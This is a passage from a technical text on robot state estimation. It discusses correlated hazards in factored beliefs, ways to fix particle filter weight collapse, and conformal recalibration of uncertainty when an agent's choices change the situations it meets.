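The direction of the error depends on the plan. If the robot had to pass both points, it would fail whenever either was blocked. The true risk would again be 10 percent, but the factored belief would give 19 percent and make the robot too cautious. If only one route can be blocked at a time, treating the routes as independent also overstates the risk of getting stuck.

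Even a weak dependence can matter. For two hazards with probability p and correlation ρ, the probability that both occur is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.2, this is 2.8 percent, nearly three times the value for independent hazards. In the crate example, with a correlation of 0.2, a reading of one crate would reduce another's variance by only 2 percent, so removing the correlation would hardly affect the estimates. A correlation of 0.2 is also about the size of a typical chance correlation among 20 members, so one could not reliably distinguish it from noise using the ensemble.

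Checking each variable separately would not reveal the fault, because the factored belief gives each route the correct 10 percent chance of being blocked. The theorem about block particle filters does not rule out the fault either, since its bound covers only quantities inside one block. The robot's engineers would have to check joint events, such as both routes being blocked on the same trip. Over 50 independent trips, this would happen about five times on average, while the factored belief predicts 0.5.

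If a plan depends on several hazards together, the agent can keep them in the same block even when they are far apart. Large blocks need many particles, so it can do this only for small groups. Poupart and Boutilier (2000), in *Value-Directed Belief State Approximation for POMDPs*, choose which dependences to drop by how much dropping them affects expected reward rather than the accuracy of the belief.

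If the dependence is unknown, the agent can use a worst-case bound, since the probability that two hazards both occur is never higher than the smaller of their individual probabilities. In the charger example the bound is 10 percent, so the robot would charge first. It would also charge first if the routes really were independent, accepting a loss of 3 to avoid an expected loss of 1.

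## Can better sampling or recalibration do what inflation cannot?

Inflation only spreads out the samples a filter already has. Better sampling can put samples where inflation never would, although large problems still need too many of them. Recalibration leaves the agent's belief alone and uses a record of past errors to correct its stated uncertainty. It can make a "90 percent" interval contain the true value 90 percent of the time on average, but this guarantee weakens when the agent's own choices affect the situations it meets.

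### Drawing particles with the new reading in view

Unlike the bootstrap filter, the "optimal" proposal, which Snyder analyses, uses the new reading when it draws each particle's random motion.

Suppose crates may shift a little between readings. In units of 10 centimetres, a crate's predicted position has a variance of 1, half from uncertainty in the old belief and half from random motion since the last reading. The camera's noise also has a variance of 1. One particle places the crate at 10 centimetres, and the camera reads 16. The bootstrap filter draws the particle's new position from a distribution centred on 10 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 7.1. The "optimal" proposal first applies a Kalman update to the random motion, with a gain of 0.5/1.5, so its distribution is centred on 12 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 5.8. The particle's weight then depends only on how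 well its old position predicted the reading.

Write a² for the inherited variance and q² for the new variance. With a noise variance of 1, each crate adds the following amount to τ², the variance of the log weights:

bootstrap: (a² + q²)(1 + 1.5a² + 1.5q²)

"optimal": a²(1 + q² + 1.5a²) / (1 + q²)²

With a² = q² = 0.5, these are 2.5 and 0.5. So with 1,000 particles each, the "optimal" proposal collapses about as badly for 800 crates as the bootstrap filter does for 160. The number of particles needed still grows exponentially, but in Snyder's simulations the exponent was 4.6 times smaller than for the bootstrap filter, close to the predicted factor of 5. Snyder expects the method to help in systems with tens or hundreds of dimensions.

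The proposal is "optimal" only in the sense that a particle's weight no longer varies with the random draw. Sampling from it is easy when the noise is Gaussian and the sensor is linear, but difficult in general. For crates that never move, q² is zero and the two expressions are equal, because the reading can affect only the random part of the motion.

### Adding noise or fresh particles

Particle reinvigoration restores variety after resampling. The filter either moves each copy slightly at random or replaces a few particles with fresh ones.

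Both versions effectively change the transition model. If the filter adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres at each of 50 resamplings, the position of a crate that no reading covers becomes uncertain by 14 centimetres, even if nobody has touched it. The filter can prevent this growth by first pulling the particles towards their mean, but if the belief has two peaks, this moves particles into the unlikely positions between them.

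Fresh particles are useful after a surprise. Suppose all 1,000 particles have a crate flush with the wall, somebody pulls it out 30 centimetres, and the camera's noise is 2 centimetres. If the filter replaces 10 particles with random positions between 0 and 50 centimetres, there is an 82 percent chance that at least one lands within 4 centimetres of the crate. That particle then gets almost all the weight. If ten crates moved at once, a particle with all ten positions redrawn at random would have about a one in 100 million chance of being that close on every crate.

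Replacing 1 percent of the particles at every step is roughly the same as assuming a 1 percent chance that somebody has moved the crate to a random place. If people do move the crate, the designer should include that in the model. Otherwise, replacing particles makes the robot's estimate more uncertain than it should be.

### Calculating part of the belief exactly

Rao-Blackwellization reduces the number of quantities the particles have to cover. The filter samples only the difficult part of the state, and each particle carries a formula, usually a Gaussian, for the rest. FastSLAM, the mapping method described earlier, works this way. The name comes from a theorem implying that replacing a random draw with its conditional average never increases an estimate's variance.

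Suppose the robot with 160 crates is also unsure of its distance from the wall, with a variance of 1, and this distance shifts all the camera's readings equally. A bootstrap filter has to sample 161 numbers for each particle, and it collapses. A Rao-Blackwellized filter samples only the robot's distance for each particle and uses a small Kalman filter for each crate. With 1,000 particles, its effective sample size is about 110.

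*Rao-Blackwellized POMDP Planning* (Lee, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) used the idea for planning as well as for updating the belief. A simulated robot without GPS had to reach a target while avoiding an obstacle, using noisy distances and bearings to known landmarks. The particles sampled its heading, and an approximate Kalman filter inside each particle tracked its position. Over 100 simulations, this filter with 100 particles generally had a larger share of effective particles than a bootstrap filter with 1,000, which also needed added noise after resampling. Each update took 9 milliseconds, compared with 32 for the bootstrap filter. With 1,000 particles, the Rao-Blackwellized filter would have been slower than the bootstrap filter, at 91 milliseconds.

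Lee and colleagues' planner, RB-POMCPOW, modifies POMCPOW by representing each particle's Gaussian with a few fixed, weighted points. With 50 simulations per decision, it earned about as much reward as POMCPOW did with 1,000, and it planned about seven times faster. It failed to solve the problem with the two coarsest sets of points, and making the sets finer soon stopped improving the reward. When they instead drew random positions from the Gaussians, the planner did worse than with an ordinary particle filter unless it ran many simulations. The test problem had only three state variables, so the results don't show how well the method works on large problems.

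### Choosing the number of particles as needed

A planner can also spend its particles where the belief is wide. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Online Packing-guided Search for POMDPs*, do this in a planner called AdaOPS. It divides the state space into a grid and counts the cells, k, that a belief's particles occupy. It then uses about

N = (k − 1)/(2ζ) × [1 − 2/(9(k − 1)) + z√(2/(9(k − 1)))]³

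particles, where ζ is the acceptable Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true belief and z is 1.645 for 95 percent confidence. With ζ = 0.05, a belief that occupies 2 cells gets 38 particles, one that occupies 20 gets about 300, and one that occupies 100 gets about 1,230.

This rule cannot detect a belief that is already too narrow. If the particles no longer cover a possible crate position, they occupy fewer cells, so the planner uses even fewer particles.

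AdaOPS also resamples only when the effective sample size falls below half the number of particles. It merges simulated observations that lead to nearly the same particle weights, such as camera readings of 14.1 and 14.2 centimetres, so it can keep many particles at a node of its tree without creating a branch for every reading.

Wu and colleagues gave each planner one second per step on five problems. In Laser Tag a robot chases a target, in Rock Sample a rover looks for good rocks, and in Roomba a vacuum cleaner locates itself with either a bumper or a laser range sensor. The Light Dark scores use a different scale from those reported earlier.

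| Planner | Laser Tag | Rock Sample | Roomba, bumper | Roomba, laser | Light Dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DESPOT | −10.71 | 15.67 | −2.18 | −0.84 | 2.50 |
| POMCPOW | −10.15 | 10.40 | −2.28 | −0.50 | 3.23 |
| AdaOPS | −8.31 | 17.16 | −1.48 | −0.09 | 3.79 |
| AdaOPS, fixed number of particles | −8.79 | – | −1.71 | −0.20 | 3.72 |
| AdaOPS, no merging | −9.84 | 17.10 | – | −0.51 | 1.50 |

AdaOPS had the best score on every problem, but adapting the number of particles explains little of its lead. Adapting helped most in Laser Tag, where the belief starts spread over the whole map and then shrinks. In Light Dark its effect was within the margin of error, while merging raised the score from 1.50 to 3.79. Wu and colleagues suggest that a wide belief can need so many particles that too little time is left for searching. In Rock Sample, where each rock is either good or bad, the adaptive rule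 always returns the minimum number. Wu and colleagues attribute AdaOPS's lead there to more accurate beliefs deep in the tree, and describe DESPOT and POMCPOW as overoptimistic about future uncertainty. Their convergence proof assumes that the planner never resamples, so it does not cover the adaptive filter.

A more accurate belief helps only if the policy can use it. In *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability*, Gupta, Crowe and colleagues (2026) used eight tasks to compare ways for a neural network to summarize the particles for the policy, keeping the particle filter fixed. Summaries that allowed the belief to be reconstructed accurately were not necessarily good for control. Training the summary to predict something relevant to the task often helped, but it could do harm by discarding the uncertainty an agent needs to recognize when to gather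 information.

### Discounting the observations

A filter can also make weight collapse less likely by treating the readings as less precise than they are.

Suppose the robot with 160 crates assumes a camera noise variance of 10 when the true value is 1. The effective sample size of 1,000 bootstrap particles rises from below 2 to about 46, but the robot now learns little from its camera. Even with unlimited particles, the mean squared error for each crate would fall only from 1 to 0.83, compared with 0.5 for exact inference using the true noise variance. The stated variance would be 0.91, so the belief would be slightly too wide.

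In *Improving particle filter performance by smoothing observations*, Robinson, Grooms and Kleiber (2017) discount only the fine detail in the readings. Their filter assumes the correct noise for broad patterns and progressively more noise for smaller ones. Smoothing the readings before the update has the same effect. They tested this with 400 particles on a simple model of a randomly forced, flowing field, with 64 readings at a time. According to the theory of weight collapse, the standard filter would have needed about 10²⁶ particles, and the filter with the strongest smoothing about 8,000.

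With 400 particles, the strongest smoothing raised the median effective sample size about thirtyfold, though the filter still collapsed occasionally. The spread rose from 36 to 71 percent of the error, so the belief was still too narrow. The error of the mean changed little. The best amount of smoothing improved the CRPS, which scores the whole distribution, by up to 25 percent. With 16 readings instead of 64, only a narrow range of settings helped, because the filter could lose less detail without harm.

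The method suits fluids, whose small features are hard to predict and often matter less to a forecast. But the details that smoothing removes may be the ones that are hazardous to a robot. If nine crates in a row are flush with the wall and a tenth sticks out by 30 centimetres, the average protrusion is 3 centimetres, and a robot that plans with that average could hit the tenth crate.

### Correcting the stated uncertainty afterwards

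Conformal prediction widens or narrows an interval according to how often similar intervals were wrong in the past. In the basic form, the agent collects n cases in which it later learned the truth and calculates a score for each, such as the size of its error divided by its stated standard deviation. To get intervals that contain the truth with probability 1 − α, it takes the kth smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. With 99 cases and α = 0.1, this is the 90th smallest. If that score is 2.2, future intervals extend 2.2 stated standard deviations on either side of the estimate.

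The guarantee requires only that the new case be exchangeable with the old ones, so that its score is equally likely to take any rank. It holds even if the errors are not Gaussian or the model is wrong.

A "90 percent" interval normally extends 1.64 standard deviations each way. If the robot uses a five-member square-root filter and its errors are Gaussian, that interval misses the crate about 19 percent of the time. Inflating the spread by 1.19, the factor found earlier, lowers the miss rate only to 13 percent. Conformal prediction would extend the interval to about 2.2 standard deviations each way and lower the miss rate to 10 percent. It can do this because it is calibrated on the misses themselves, which reflect the variation between ensembles.

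The correction cannot identify which ensembles are too narrow by chance. The 10 percent miss rate is an average, and for the narrowest eighth of the ensembles the corrected interval would still miss about 37 percent of the time. The correction also leaves the estimate itself unchanged.

Weather changes with the seasons, so past and future forecasts are not exchangeable. Asch, Rossellini and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*, therefore use an online version, which keeps adjusting. In its simplest form, it adds a margin c to both ends of the interval and changes c after each outcome:

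c → c + η(miss − α).

Here "miss" is 1 if the truth fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and η is a step size. For a 90 percent interval, a miss raises c by 0.9η and a hit lowers it by 0.1η, so the margin is stable when one forecast in ten misses.

They applied this correction to five-day and other forecasts of temperature and rain from 2022 to 2024, made by GenCast, by ECMWF's neural ensemble AIFS-ENS, and by NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations with neural networks. Before correction, the "90 percent" intervals in most cases contained the true value less than 90 percent of the time, and even less often on days of extreme heat or rain. Afterwards, average coverage was almost exactly 90 percent, coming within 1 percentage point of the target in days and within 0.1 points after about a month. The spread-error ratio generally improved and the CRPS barely changed, so the better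 coverage did not come from needlessly wide intervals. On extreme days, coverage improved for temperature but remained imperfect, and it improved only marginally for rain.

The online method guarantees only that the long-run miss rate will be close to α. After T forecasts, the two differ by at most (b + ητ)/(ηT), where b is the range of possible values and τ is the number of steps before the truth is known. If crates stick out by up to a metre, η is 1 centimetre and τ is 1, this bound is still about 10 percentage points after 1,000 crates. Convergence is usually much faster, as it was for the weather. But even if the miss rate were exactly α, all the misses could fall on the most dangerous crates.

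Asch and colleagues also correct each place and variable separately. This breaks the relations between them, so the corrected intervals can miss a joint risk, just as a factored belief can. Because the method outputs intervals, it suits a planner that leaves safety margins but not one that searches from particles.

### When the agent's choices change what it meets

A robot's margins affect where it drives, and people may react to the robot, so future cases can differ from past ones in several ways.

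The only change may be in which situations the agent meets. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) deals with a model that proposes new molecules based on its training data, so the test cases depend on that data. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) extends the approach to agents that choose new cases repeatedly. Both assume that the relation between inputs and outcomes stays fixed. For example, the robot can choose busier corridors as long as crates in a given corridor behave as before.

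Choosing a plan by its interval causes a further problem, similar to the optimizer's curse. Suppose ten gaps are equally wide, and the robot has an independent lower limit on each gap's width that is correct 90 percent of the time. If it picks the gap with the highest limit, that limit is too high with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual guarantee no longer holds when a policy is chosen this way.

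Their repair starts from a policy already known to be safe. It limits how much more often the new policy may take any action than the safe one did, and sets this limit from the safe policy's record. An action the new policy would take three times as often counts three times in the estimated risk. The method moves gradually from the safe policy towards the new one and stops before the estimated risk, with an allowance for limited data, exceeds the permitted level. The agent must know its own action probabilities, and the world must respond to each action as it did before. In a test on designing biomolecules, a moderate risk limit even improved the results, because the agent wasted fewer trials on infeasible designs.

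People who react to the robot violate that last condition. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, studied a simulated car and a pedestrian who moves away from it. The car plans around a circle of radius r that should contain the pedestrian throughout 90 percent of trips. A smaller circle lets it drive closer, which changes how the pedestrian walks. Their method records trips under the current plan, finds the radius q that would have been large enough, and adds an allowance for the next change of plan:

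new radius = q + κ × |new radius − old radius|.

The factor κ is an upper limit on how strongly the pedestrian's path responds, through the car's plan, to a change in the radius. If the old radius is 2 metres, q is 1 metre and κ is 0.5, the new radius is 1.33 metres.

Recalibrating without the allowance would have used a radius of 1 metre straight away. In the simulation, coverage under that approach dropped to nearly zero in the early rounds and recovered only when the radius stopped changing. With the allowance, coverage stayed at the 90 percent target while the radius shrank. In a second test with drones, no method caused a collision, probably because the other drones had learned to avoid collisions.

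The method of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues requires a safe first plan, a known limit on how strongly others react, and many trips under each plan. They prove safety for each round if κ is below 1, but convergence only if κ is below 1/3. The drone test used κ = 0.6, so the proof does not cover the convergence observed there. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that one recent online alternative guarantees only a long-run average, and that an earlier iterative method has a proof of convergence but not of coverage after each change of policy.

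Some reactions are too strong for any such guarantee. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, consider a predictor that engineers retrain until its predictions match the behaviour those predictions cause. Suppose pedestrians step aside by 20 centimetres plus half of what the robot expects. The robot's expectation then settles at 40 centimetres. If the 20 were 21, it would settle at 42, so the feedback turns a 1-centimetre error into a 2-centimetre one. In general, if the world's reaction is at most L times the change in the predictor, errors can grow by a factor of 1/(1 − L). The data needed for a given accuracy then grows by a factor of 1/(1 − L)², which is 4 for L = 0.5 and 100 for L = 0.9.

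When L is 1 or more, Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that no method with finite data can guarantee both correct coverage and informative intervals in every such environment. This is a worst-case result, so a particular environment may be easier. When L is below 1, their guarantee holds only once the predictor has settled. In a partly simulated credit-scoring test, intervals calibrated on old data fell well below the target of 90 percent coverage as applicants adapted more strongly. Retraining and then recalibrating on fresh data kept coverage near the target.

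### Matching the remedy to the error

| Remedy | Error it addresses | What it needs to know | What it cannot fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Optimal" proposal | Weight collapse | The distribution of the new state given the old state and the reading | Exponential growth in particles, or collapse when nothing moves at random |
| Reinvigoration | Identical particles, unmodelled changes | How far and how often the state can change | Many simultaneous changes |
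| Rao-Blackwellization | Sampling error | Which part of the state has a good formula | Collapse in the part it still samples |
| Adaptive particle numbers | Too few particles for a wide belief | A suitable grid | Possibilities that no particle represents |
| Smoothed observations | Collapse caused by many readings | Which details matter least | Hazards that are themselves small details |
| Conformal recalibration | Wrong average coverage, whatever the cause | The truth in comparable past cases | Inaccurate estimates, or individual beliefs that are too narrow |
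| Recalibration with an allowance for policy changes | Shifts that the agent causes | A limit on how strongly the world reacts | Reactions stronger than that limit |

An agent can use several of these methods together. Robinson and colleagues note that smoothing can be combined with better proposals and localization. Recalibration should come last, because any later change to the sampling would make its record of past errors outdated.
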